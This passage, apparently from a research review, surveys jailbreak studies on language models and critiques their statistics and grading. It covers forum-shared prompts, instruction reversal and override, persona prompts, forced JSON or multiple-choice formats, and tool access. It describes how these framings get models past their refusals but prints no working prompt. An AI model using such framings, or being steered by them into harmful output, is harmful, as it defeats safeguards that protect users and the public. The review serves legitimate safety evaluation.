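The abusive tone may have made these replies easier to filter. In the first version, OpenAI's moderation guard classifier cut the ASR of "Opposite" by 12.2 points, compared with an average of 3.2 points across the clusters. Two other safeguards also did better on this cluster than their averages. The paper says the safeguards were more effective against "Virtualization" too, but its figures support this for only one of the three.

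In the longer study, the moderation tool reduced the mean ASR by 9.1 points, and the other two safeguards reduced it by 3.0 and 1.9 points. The moderation tool reduced the ASR of the most effective prompt by 43.1 points.

### The change in GPT-3.5 in November 2023

Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller clusters.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Baseline rate | Mean ASR, large clusters | Mean ASR, smaller clusters |
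|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The June update made little difference, but in November about 71% of the prompts from the large clusters succeeded less than 10% of the time. Some of the remaining successes may be judging errors, because the judge had often passed failed replies in the hand-labelled sample.

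The baseline hardly changed, so GPT-3.5 had not become stricter about the questions themselves. A user was now four times as likely to get an answer by asking directly as by using one of these prompts. The researchers also put harmless questions, such as simple arithmetic, inside prompts that no longer worked, and the model still refused. It was apparently reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the request, much as Claude v1.3 had with the role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tested.

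Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard. They could not tell from their tests whether it was a separate filter or a change to the model's training. Rewording the prompts restored some of their lost effectiveness. Detectors may therefore need retraining as prompts change, a problem studied in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025).

The prompts from smaller clusters held up slightly better, and three of them still worked more than 80% of the time. This may be because OpenAI had concentrated on the most widely shared prompts.

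### What collected prompts can show

A collection like this is good evidence of which prompts people shared and for how long. It can also show how prompts spread. New prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The first recorded date may be well after a prompt was written, though. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and some of the people sharing it had asked others to keep it off public platforms so it wouldn't be detected.

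Wide circulation is only weak evidence that a prompt works. Before November 2023, prompts from the small clusters did nearly as well on GPT-3.5 as those from the large ones. Votes may be a somewhat better guide. On one website that Shen and colleagues used, people could vote for or against each jailbreak and change their votes later. *JailbreaksOverTime* treats the net total as a signal of how well a prompt had worked over time. But people may vote for a prompt that worked on an easy request, and the votes have no baseline for comparison.

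A collection of forum prompts cannot show how often people use each one. Some may go unused, while thousands of people may copy others without posting anything. Measuring use would require records of conversations.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined six public datasets containing 2.2 million conversations and used automated toxicity scores to find jailbreaks. They counted a jailbreak as successful if both the user's and the model's text scored as toxic, and as failed if only the user's did. By this definition, about 5% of the conversations were jailbreak attempts, and a third of those succeeded.

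These figures are a poor estimate of how common jailbreaks are. The definition would include a mutually abusive chat in which nobody tried to bypass the model's safeguards, and exclude a polite request that got a dangerous answer. It also does not separate reversal or API-style prompts from other kinds.

The records are more useful for tracking change over time. In the one large dataset with suitable dates, Creo and colleagues found that models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, while users' messages stayed about as toxic as before. They attribute the change to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Forum jailbreaks still worked 67.1% of the time on the June version of GPT-3.5, but the two findings are compatible because a model can answer a forbidden question in civil language. Most of the replies that Shen and colleagues collected were not toxic, even in the most toxic cluster.

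### Newer collections

For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 items from online communities between January and May 2025. Their software searched Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X for relevant keywords, and a language model assessed the results. They tested the items on nine commercial models and found that psychological manipulation worked significantly better than technical exploits. In some model families, the more capable models were more vulnerable.

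These results are hard to compare with those from 2023 because Gasmi and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities in general, including prompt injection, and used different models and methods. They also found that attacks transferred poorly between models, whereas many of the 2023 prompts had worked on models other than their targets. Newer models have since replaced the ones Gasmi and colleagues tested, so the study does not show how current models respond.

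One of the surveys titled *SoK* built a larger collection of 445,752 prompts from 48 sources, mostly by merging datasets that researchers had already released. Some of the prompts are plain harmful requests with no jailbreak technique. A collection like this is useful for testing defences, but its size is not evidence of what people share on forums.

Nobody can now repeat the 2023 study on all of the same sources, because Reddit banned the forum devoted to ChatGPT jailbreaks in December 2025. The forum had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected from it, and more than 229,000 by the time of the ban (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

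## Controlled tests of instruction reversal and override

Forum prompts usually mix techniques, but a few researchers have sorted prompts by type and reported a success rate for each. In 2026, Failure-First counted 88% of instruction-reversal attempts as broad successes, but there were only 16 attempts. A larger test of instruction override, published in November 2026, found almost no gain over asking directly.

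### Reversal in one prompt collection

Failure-First took 149 prompts from a public collection and sorted them by technique. About 61% were persona prompts, which replace the model's identity with an unrestricted character. Another 24% were reversal prompts, in which the user asks for a refusal and then its opposite. The project drew 30 prompts at random for each of two models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Nemotron-3-Super, and always used the same mild question, how to pick a lock.

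Another language model graded the replies. Attacks succeeded more often against DeepSeek than against Nemotron on the broad count (73.3% versus 63.3%), but less often on the strict count (30.0% versus 50.0%), because most of the successes against DeepSeek were hedged answers. The breakdown by prompt type uses only the broad count.

| Type of prompt | Attempts | Broad successes | Broad ASR | 95% interval |
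|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 16 | 14 | 88% | 64% to 97% |
| Persona | 36 | 23 | 64% | 48% to 78% |
| All others | 8 | 4 | 50% | 22% to 78% |

Failure-First published the percentages and the number of attempts, and the success counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit them. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96, the limits are

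(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The test does not establish that reversal prompts work better than persona prompts. Their intervals overlap widely. Because intervals can overlap a little even when a difference is statistically significant, a direct comparison is more informative, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.11. If the two types worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this unusual about one time in ten.

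Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every attempt as independent. The prompts came from one collection, many share a structure, and some may have been in the samples for both models. Several of the 14 successes could therefore be due to one shared wording that happened to suit the question.

The three types add up to 41 successes in 60 attempts, or 68.3%, but Failure-First reports a combined broad rate of 69.5% and a strict rate of 40.7%, which fit 41 and 24 successes out of 59. One DeepSeek reply probably went ungraded and was left out of some totals, because Failure-First's *The 67 Percent Wall* gives DeepSeek's rates as 75.9% and 31.0%, which fit 22 and 9 successes out of 29. The missing reply hardly changes the combined result, but losing one reply from a group of 16 would change that group's rate by several points.

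A bigger problem is that the write-up doesn't report how often the two models answer the plain question, so its figures can't show whether the persona prompts made an answer more or less likely. Lock-picking is a hobby as well as a burglar's skill, and many models would probably explain it to anyone who asked. If these two answer the plain question nine times out of ten, the persona prompts made an answer less likely, as some forum prompts did on PaLM 2 in 2023, but if they almost always refuse it, the prompts were very effective.

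### Replies that look like refusals

Besides ordinary refusals, the grading scheme includes "hallucination refusals", a category that matters especially for reversal and that the project has described in two ways. *The 67 Percent Wall* describes them as replies that imitate a refusal without any sign that the model's safety training was at work, and counts them as failed attacks. *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026*, the project's annual report (Wedd, 2026), describes them as replies that are framed as refusals but contain the harmful content, and counts them as successes in a third, wider success rate.

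The choice can change a result greatly. When the project tested Nemotron Nano 30B on prompts from the same collection, the model complied in 2 of 15 attempts and gave hallucination refusals in 8, so its broad rate was 13.3%, by far the lowest of seven models. If all eight replies contained the answer, the rate would have been 66.7%, the same as for four of the other six models.

A successful reversal prompt should produce this kind of reply, so a grader that misclassifies such replies will undercount successes more for reversal than for other techniques. The main test had only two failures in 16 attempts, which left little room for undercounting, but the undercount could be serious in a test on more resistant models.

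### The pilot and later runs

In an earlier pilot, Failure-First tested six hand-picked prompts from the collection, again with one mild question. The prompts worked in 20 of 24 attempts.

| Model | Successes out of 6 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 6 | 61% to 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 44% to 97% |
| GLM-5 | 5 | 44% to 97% |
| Cogito 2.1 | 4 | 30% to 90% |

Failure-First reports that reversal worked every time in the pilot. Four of the pilot's 24 attempts failed, so at most 20 used reversal, and the researchers had picked prompts with a record of success. The pilot shows that some reversal prompts could work on several models, but not how well reversal prompts work in general.

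The most informative reply came from GLM-5, which explicitly refused and then gave a substantive answer. Shallow safety training allows this. The reply also shows that the prompt did not need to hide the nature of the request. In a later run, Failure-First examined 12 replies in which a model complied and its reasoning was visible. In 10 of them, the model identified the prompt as a jailbreak in its reasoning before answering. Those replies came from two models and mostly persona-based prompts, so they are weak evidence about reversal itself.

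Failure-First then extended the collection test to more models but did not report a separate rate for reversal. In *The 67 Percent Wall*, five of seven models had broad rates between 63% and 67%, which the project presented as a possible common failure rate. But three of those models had 10 successes in 15 attempts, and the interval for that result runs from 42% to 85%, so models with quite different true rates could easily have produced the same count. Their strict rates ranged from 10% to 60%.

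These figures are unstable. GLM-5 failed in 5 of 6 attempts (83%) in the pilot, but a later synthesis by Failure-First gives a rate of 20% on the larger set of prompts, and a summary of the same round of work gives 0%. The project may not have tested the same model each time, since the pilot lists GLM-5 at about a tenth of the size given in the synthesis. The synthesis also reports higher rates from a word-based grading method than from a model grader, at 47% versus 20% for GLM-5 and 85% versus 50% for Cogito.

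Wedd writes that the project does not make claims based on fewer than 20 samples, which would rule out the 88% figure for reversal. Another Failure-First report describes this round's findings as directional signals, which seems right. Reversal prompts sometimes worked on models available in early 2026, and they may have worked better than the other prompts in one collection.

### Override compared with asking directly

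In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) ran a larger test that included a baseline. They gave seven open-weight models 50 prompts from each of five families. One family consisted of direct requests for harmful content, and another used instruction override. None used reversal.

Their main judge, a language model, labelled each reply as harmful, partially harmful, a refusal or confused. In the rates below, harmful and partially harmful replies count as successes. Each cell has 50 prompts, so one reply changes its rate by two percentage points.

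| Model | Direct request | Override | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 36% | −10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 6% | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 8% | +4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 4% | +4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 2% | +2 |
| All seven | 7.7% | 8.0% | +0.3 |

Across all seven models, override succeeded in 28 of 350 attempts and direct requests in 27 of 350. Mistral-7B accounts for most of the successes with both methods. On the other six models, override succeeded in 10 of 300 attempts and direct requests in 4 of 300, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

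The judge rated more than half of the replies to hypothetical framings and to disguised text as at least partly harmful. The models could therefore produce such content and the judge could recognize it, so the low rate for override means that it drew out little harmful content, not that the judge missed everything.

A 95% interval for the pooled difference runs from about −4 to +4 points, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from override. The direct requests are also an imperfect baseline, because Niloy and Rahaman apparently did not put the same 50 requests through all five framings. They describe five sets of prompts that cover similar kinds of harm. If the override set contained more serious requests, that would hide some of override's effect.

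Most of the successes were partial. The judge rated only 45 of all 1,750 replies as fully harmful, and 25 of those were responses to disguised text. The other four families, including direct requests and override, accounted for the remaining 20, in 1,400 attempts. Override's rate of fully harmful replies was therefore below 6%, even if it produced all 20.

### A difference between models that came from an apostrophe

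Niloy and Rahaman also scored every reply by rule. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a listed refusal phrase or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a successful jailbreak otherwise. By this measure, the overall success rate was 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which made the newer model look much less safe.

Under the main judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. The rules had counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals as successes because the phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, while the model often used curly ones. Removing those 49 from its 102 successes gives a rate of 21.2%, which closes most of the gap. The rules also counted as successes some replies in which a model had failed to decode disguised text.

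The main judge, Phi-4-14B, is also one of the seven models under test, and it judged only the first 500 characters of each reply. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet fully checked it against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. On direct requests to Mistral-7B, the two judges put the rate of harm at 46% and 16%, so even the baseline in this study depends heavily on the judge.

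### Mixed prompts on small models

In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026), Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues tested ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 94 prompts from online communities, code repositories and research papers. Override was one of five prompt categories, which also included role-play and long prompts with several steps, but the paper gives only one rate per model for all the prompts together.

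Attack success rates ranged from 0% to 71.3%. The attacks never succeeded against six of the models, including both with 7 billion parameters. The four models they did succeed against were the smallest tested, and each had a larger model in the same family with a rate of 0%. The models ranked very differently on a second set of 73 prompts, which the researchers describe as jailbreaks, so the first results may not mean that a slightly larger model is enough to resist such attacks.

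| Model | First set (94 prompts) | Second set (73 prompts) | Second set, finished replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 71.3% | 11.0% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.8% | 67.1% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 34.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9% | 9.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 49.3% | 69.2% |

Between the first and second sets of prompts, successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0 to 36, while Qwen3 1.7B went from the most vulnerable model to one of the safer ones. The choice of prompts evidently mattered at least as much as the model. Within the second set, success rates ranged from 0% to 50% depending on the source of the prompts, and some popular forum jailbreaks no longer worked.

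The published rates count timeouts as failed attacks. The last column is included because between 18 and 31 of the 73 attempts on each of these models timed out. A sixth model, Qwen3 4B, produced no usable replies to the second set, so its rate of zero is not evidence of safety.

Some zeros in the first set are doubtful for a similar reason. Mistral 7B and Phi-3 often returned nothing, which Jaiswal and colleagues interpret as a safety mechanism blocking the reply before it began. For a model that researchers run themselves, a technical fault seems at least as likely. In Niloy and Rahaman's study, Mistral-7B complied at least partly with 46% of direct requests, which is hard to explain if Mistral models have a strict hidden safeguard, although the two studies may have used different versions.

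Jaiswal and colleagues counted both partial compliance and a refusal followed by unsafe help as successful attacks. That rule would suit a study of reversal, but the paper has no reversal category and reports no success rate for plain requests. Its evidence on override is therefore indirect. Some small models were vulnerable to a set of prompts that included overrides, but the results don't show how much the overrides contributed.

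### Harm scores in place of success rates

Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) covered more models and a wider range of questions in *LJ-Bench*. They wrote 630 questions about 76 types of crime, based mainly on Californian law and a model code that many US states have drawn on. They put the questions to 16 models, both plainly and with up to nine kinds of jailbreak per model.

The benchmark has no row for reversal. The closest match is a well-known early persona prompt, which is partly an override because it also tells the model to disregard its rules. Three other rows combine several techniques.

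A language model scored each reply from 1, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 5, for highly detailed and harmful information. The main results are averages of these scores, which cannot be converted into an attack success rate. An average of 3 could mean that every reply scored 3, or that half scored 1 and half scored 5.

The fixed prompts barely raised scores above those for plain questions on two of the open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2B. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and Mistral-7B were much more vulnerable. These results agree fairly well with those of Niloy and Rahaman, whose override prompts never worked on Llama-3.1-8B and whose most vulnerable model was also from Mistral.

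Adaptive attacks worked on the closed models even though these models resisted fixed prompts. On the GPT and Gemini models, the two adaptive methods brought average scores to 4.5 or more in all four broad categories of crime, except for one score of 4.2. Those models included o1 and o3-mini, the most resistant GPT models tested.

### Why the results differ

The 88% for reversal and the 8% for override come from studies that differ in too many other ways to show whether reversal is more effective. Reversal may well be harder to resist, since a model can refuse an override outright, while a reversal prompt makes the refusal part of the task.

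Chouldechova and colleagues compare this kind of problem to a medical trial that sets three-year survival under one treatment against two-year survival under another. Each figure may be accurate, but the comparison does not say which treatment is better. In their notation, the chance that a single attempt succeeds can be written as

α = Pr[s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1], with P drawn from D

Here P is a harmful request, D the range of requests the study covers, τ the jailbreak's change to the request, L the model and s the standard for success. A comparison of two techniques should change only τ, but Failure-First's test and Niloy and Rahaman's test differed in D, τ, L and s.

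Both studies tested persona prompts, which allows a rough check on how much factors other than prompt type affect the results. Failure-First reported 64%, while Niloy and Rahaman reported 14% for role-play, a gap of 50 points between prompts of broadly the same type. Much of the 80-point gap between reversal and override could therefore come from the models, the questions, the judges or the quality of the individual prompts.

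Prompt quality may explain much of this. Wedd reports that older persona prompts achieved broad success in only 1.2% of 1,210 attempts. The same project found 64% for persona prompts in the newer collection. Developers have had years to train against the older prompts, while someone chose to keep and publish those in the newer collection, presumably because they had worked on something. A category such as "persona" or "reversal" may be too broad to have a typical success rate.

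In Wedd's data, broad rates across all kinds of attack also varied by developer, from 11.0% for Anthropic's models to 61.1% for those of Liquid, a smaller company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never failed in more than 60 attempts each with standard attacks, but neither was in the collection test. None of these studies reports a reversal rate for a leading closed model, so the 88% is not an estimate for one.

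Models also answer some kinds of harmful requests far more readily than others. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), models gave unsafe replies to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime and 20.31% of those about sexual content. With jailbreaks, the rate for sexual content fell to 17.67%, so a study that used only requests about sexual content could conclude that jailbreaks make models safer. Failure-First's result could have the same problem because it used a single question, about locks. *The 67 Percent Wall* acknowledges that more harmful requests may produce a different pattern.

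Finally, the judges applied different standards. Both main studies counted partial answers, but a judge has to decide how much content makes a reply "partial". Partial answers also differ in harm, as with a hedged explanation of a lock and a vague reply about violence. Model graders often disagree on such cases. Failure-First found that their agreement fell to a kappa of 0.32 on ambiguous replies (a kappa of 0 is the level expected by chance).

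### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would give every model the same requests, ranging from mild to serious, and present each request in four ways: plainly, with a reversal, with an override, and in a control format. The control would ask for a two-part reply without any opposite or cancelled rule. If the control worked as well as reversal, the effect would come from the two-part structure rather than the instruction to write an opposite.

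Each framing would need several independently written versions, so that a result for "reversal" does not just reflect one skilful piece of wording. Researchers should also give the models harmless versions of the same tasks, because a model that cannot follow a reversal instruction will appear to resist it. The same judges should score all the complete replies without knowing which framing produced them, and people should check a sample.

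Using the same requests in every condition would let researchers compare the responses to each one and see whether override turns refusals into answers, answers into refusals, or both in roughly equal numbers. The last possibility would be consistent with the pooled difference of 0.3 points in Niloy and Rahaman's data, where override did worse than direct requests on one model and slightly better on four.

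Smaller differences take more attempts to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 88% and 64%, a simple comparison needs about 50 independent attempts with each type of prompt. Detecting a four-point gain over a baseline of 7.7% takes around 860 with each. Testing the same requests with both types of prompt would usually reduce these numbers, but repeated attempts with near-identical prompts would not count as independent.

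Some of the uncertainty would be easier to remove. Asking Failure-First's two models the lock-picking question without a jailbreak would supply the missing baseline in an afternoon. Rescoring the replies from both studies with one judge would show how much of the gap comes from grading. Niloy and Rahaman stored only the first 500 characters of each reply, so the judge could rescore only that part. That may be enough to judge an override, but in a test of reversal the stored text could include the refusal and cut off the answer that follows it.

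## Controlled tests of API-style and fixed-format framing

No large study appears to have isolated the effect of telling a model to act as an API. The evidence comes from studies of similar prompts, which tell a model to simulate a program, require structured output or claim that the model is in a diagnostic mode. Some of these studies compare the same requests with and without a fixed format, whereas the tests of instruction reversal made no such controlled comparison.

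### Simulated programs on early ChatGPT

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, collected 78 jailbreak prompts from a sharing website and sorted them into ten overlapping patterns. In one pattern, program execution, the user asks the model to act as if it were running a program, much like the "Virtualization" prompts from forums. The researchers combined each prompt with 40 questions on eight restricted topics, ran each combination five times on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and judged the replies by hand.

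Program execution had the lowest success rate of the ten patterns, at 69.0% (276 of 400 attempts), compared with 93.5% for the best pattern. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT occasionally failed to understand the purpose of the prompt and explained the program without answering the question. They considered this the main reason for the lower rate.

Two of the eight topics, political campaigning and government decision-making, inflate both figures because ChatGPT answered every question about them. Without those topics, the figure for program execution falls to 58.7% and the figure for the best pattern falls to 91.3%. The counts fit GPT-3.5 alone, but the paper gives a baseline only for GPT-4. That model answered 8 of 150 plain questions (5.3%) on the other six topics.

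The program execution figure also comes from only two prompts, since 40 questions asked five times with each of two prompts make 400 attempts. Liu and colleagues published the mean and spread of the scores for each question, so both prompts' scores can be worked out. If the same prompt did better throughout, it succeeded about 93% of the time on the six restricted topics, and the other about 25%. One of the two prompts also used some form of pretence, but the published figures do not show which did better. The low average is therefore weak evidence that simulating a program is a poor way to jailbreak a model.

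### Requests for JSON and requests hidden in data

The closest early test of output format is in *Jailbroken*. Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests both plainly and with an instruction to reply in JSON, then labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 gave forbidden content for 34% of the JSON requests and 3% of the plain ones. For Claude v1.3, the rates were 9% and 0%.

These percentages correspond to 11 successes against 1 for GPT-4 and 3 against 0 for Claude. Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.003 and 0.24, so chance could easily explain the Claude result but not the GPT-4 one. The effect may not be specific to JSON, however, since a different restriction on writing style raised the rates to 22% on GPT-4 and 25% on Claude.

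An API-style prompt can also present the request itself as data. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, and labelled the techniques used in 1,364 conversations. They grouped requests embedded in code or JSON fields with misspellings, ciphers and other disguises. This family of techniques succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations (9.4%), the lowest rate of the seven families, compared with 7 of 110 (6.4%) when students used no technique. With samples this small, the three-point difference could easily be due to chance. Some tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a secret word, did not involve harmful content.

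There is even less evidence on the separate effect of claiming that a model is in a diagnostic mode. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) tested an adaptive multi-turn attack in which such claims were a small part, and reported success rates of 42% to 100% across ten models. An attack counted as successful when the model running it gave the target's reply the highest harm score.

### Failure-First's fixed-format tests

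In 2026, Failure-First tested three leading closed models on 25 harmful requests that required a fixed format, such as JSON or code. The project excluded replies that its grader could not process, which left 19 to 23 for each model. The rates below include partial answers. The intervals use Wilson's method, and the last two columns give the project's two sets of comparison figures for other kinds of prompt.

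| Model | Successes | Fixed-format ASR | 95% interval | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 23 | 30.4% | 16% to 51% | 11.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 19 | 47.4% | 27% to 68% | 25.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 21 | 23.8% | 11% to 45% | 12.6% | 2.3% |

Fixed formats appear about two to three times as effective as other attacks in the first comparison, and five to ten times as effective in the second. Neither comparison has a true baseline, because both sets of figures come from collections of jailbreaks with different questions. Failure-First states in its introduction that it used the same 25 scenarios in both conditions, but lists the different questions among its limitations.

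The grader was a very small language model that wrongly flagged 30.8% of harmless replies as harmful. If it made the same mistake with 30.8% of failed attacks, the measured rate would be

measured rate = true rate × share of real successes caught + (1 − true rate) × 30.8%

If no attacks had succeeded, the measured rate would still be 30.8%, which is above the figures for Claude and Gemini. For GPT-5.2, if the grader caught every real success, the true rate would be about 24%, half the reported one. This does not show that the attacks failed, because the grader's error rate may well be lower on refusals than on harmless replies. But grading errors could account for much of the apparent increase.

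### Telling a format from an answer

Failure-First also graded GPT-5.2's replies with a rule that checked for helpful-looking structure. The success rate was 84.2% under this rule and 42.1% under the language-model grader. Many of the replies combined the requested structure with a refusal. The 42.1% is 8 of 19 replies, one fewer than in the table above, and the project does not explain the difference.

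On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rule-based score was instead too low, at 4.3% compared with 30.4% from the model grader. Failure-First attributes this to indirect replies that the rule did not count as partial compliance. The same correction to rule-based scores would therefore not work for both models.

A model can also refuse in the requested format, for example by returning valid JSON with the refusal in one of its fields. In a later Failure-First protocol, pattern matching had scored such replies as successes, giving an attack success rate of 100% under every defence tested. A model grader found no successes in three attempts under some of those defences. Three attempts are too few to show much about the defences, but the example shows that pattern matching can produce a perfect score by counting refusals as successes.

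The same problem affects results for small models. On models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, Failure-First found that 96% to 100% of replies had the requested structure, but the model grader rated only 43% to 63% as at least partly harmful. Some replies filled the fields with placeholders or vague text. The project also reports that these models never refused in 115 attempts, but another table in its report lists two refusals by one of them.

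### Changing the format and keeping the request

Forced-choice questions provide a better comparison. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English. They put each one to 14 models as an open question and as a multiple-choice question in which every option was harmful. On the Chinese set, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1.0% with open questions to 31.0% with multiple choice. The rate peaked at 1.7% for GPT-5 and at between 78% and 96% for the small open models.

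The judge, GPT-4o prompted with three differently worded instructions, did not count a bare option letter as a success. Three of the researchers settled any disagreements. On a stricter measure that required concrete harmful detail, the average across models still rose from about 5% to more than 50% in both languages, so the models were doing more than choosing options.

The multiple-choice version changed more than the format. It also supplied four harmful answers for the model to work with, and some versions demanded an explanation, so Chen and colleagues do not claim to have isolated one cause. When they went further and asked for a concrete procedure, the average rate on the Chinese set fell by 21.4 points, so the models could still refuse in this format.

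Usman (2026) changed only the output format in *PhantomFill*, but measured invented answers rather than harmful ones. He asked models how people had reacted to social media posts whose replies were missing. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when answering in prose, and in all 40 trials when a JSON schema required an answer. It stopped inventing reactions when the schema offered an "insufficient evidence" value, so the cause was the lack of an honest option, not JSON itself.

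If refusals work the same way, a schema with no option to refuse could weaken safety training even when an ordinary request for JSON does not. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that adding an option to refuse sharply reduced the attack's success rate on several of the more capable models. But declining to guess and refusing to help with a crime are different behaviors, and a developer may have trained one much more thoroughly than the other.

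Usman's results for most of the other models are less informative, because eight of the nine open models already invented a reaction in at least 82% of prose trials, which left little room for the format to raise the rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the required format to decline in all 40 trials, so a schema in a prompt does not always prevent a model from objecting.

### Real tools

Giving a model working tools is a step beyond telling it that it is an interface. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models 384 harmful requests each in ordinary chat, then gave them matching requests with tools such as wire transfers and patient records available. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls. Their main measure looks only at requests that the model refused in chat:

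share that fails to transfer = refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat

This share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B, so a model that refused a request in chat might still carry out a similar one.

The measure cannot show whether tools made the models less safe overall, because it leaves out requests that a model answered in chat but did not act on when it had tools. The overall rates suggest there were many such requests.

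| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 35% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 17% |
| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% |

On three of the five models, unsafe tool calls were less common than chat replies that did not refuse. Only Qwen3-14B shows a large shift towards harm, although the columns measure different things, since a reply that does not refuse may still be harmless. Low rates of tool use also explain part of the pattern. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

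Gupta and colleagues also adapted the wording of the requests, and the versions with tools specified which ones to use. The difference between conditions therefore includes the effects of both the wording and the tools.

A weaker refusal signal appears to be part of the explanation. In four of the five models, the signal measured inside the model was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

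### Are models that follow formats better more exposed?

Failure-First's *The Format-Lock Paradox* argues for a version of the competing-objectives explanation. Developers train models on far more requests for structured output than on refusals, so as models get better at following formats, their tendency to complete a requested format should grow, and safety training may not keep up.

If this claim is right, the format should raise the attack success rate more in models that follow formats better, measured against the baseline for the same requests and after accounting for differences in safety training. A high success rate on capable models would not be enough to support the claim. Capable models could have a lower rate than weak ones and still fit it, provided the format raised their rate by more.

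Failure-First's figures roughly fit this pattern. Attacks on Qwen3 1.7B succeeded 43% to 63% of the time with fixed formats and 55% of the time across the project's other tests, so the format made no clear difference. The three leading models had higher rates with fixed formats than in either comparison. But the different questions and the unreliable grader also affect this pattern. The project did not measure how well the models follow formats, and ranked them partly on GPT-5.2's reputation for code.

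In its own follow-up, however, Failure-First concluded that the data did not support the idea that exposure grows with capability. It tested four models with between 1.2 and about 200 billion parameters on 20 prompts each, and found strict success rates of 70% to 90%, with no significant differences between models. Six of the 20 prompts were harmless controls, and the published intervals imply that the rates include them. For o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, removing six answered controls would reduce the rate from 80% to 71%.

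Chen and colleagues' results are a better test because they allow comparisons within model families. Each result is a model's highest rate across the formats the team tried.

| Smaller and larger model | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 50.3% and 31.0% | 44.0% and 34.3% |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 | 19.0% and 1.7% | 12.0% and 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 82.7% and 39.0% | 74.7% and 21.3% |
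| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Max | 86.7% and 65.7% | 99.7% and 66.0% |

The larger model was less vulnerable in all eight comparisons. Baseline rates were low on average, so baseline differences are unlikely to explain gaps this large. But the result depends on the questions. On a Chinese set that GPT-5 had written, its peak rate was 82.7%, close to GPT-5 mini's 84.0%, though some of those questions may have been less clearly harmful.

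Skill at following a format can also help a model refuse. In another Failure-First test, Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, filled the requested fields with notices that policy prevented an answer. Only 2 of 11 attacks on it worked, compared with 10 of 11 on DeepSeek V3.2, another very large model. The samples are tiny, and the project uses this research to promote its commercial services, but even one clear case shows that a model can follow the format without giving the harmful content.

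Usman's results do not follow model size either. When fields were required, Claude Haiku 4.5 never invented a reaction, while the larger Sonnet 4.6 invented one in 90% of trials and Opus 4.8, the most capable of the three, in 13%. Gupta and colleagues likewise found no link between size and unsafe tool calls in their five models. Size is only a rough proxy for skill at following formats, but on this evidence, how a developer trains a model seems to matter more than how capable it is. The general claim looks doubtful, but the narrower claim that a model needs some skill with a format before the format can affect its safety remains plausible.

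### The matched experiment still needed

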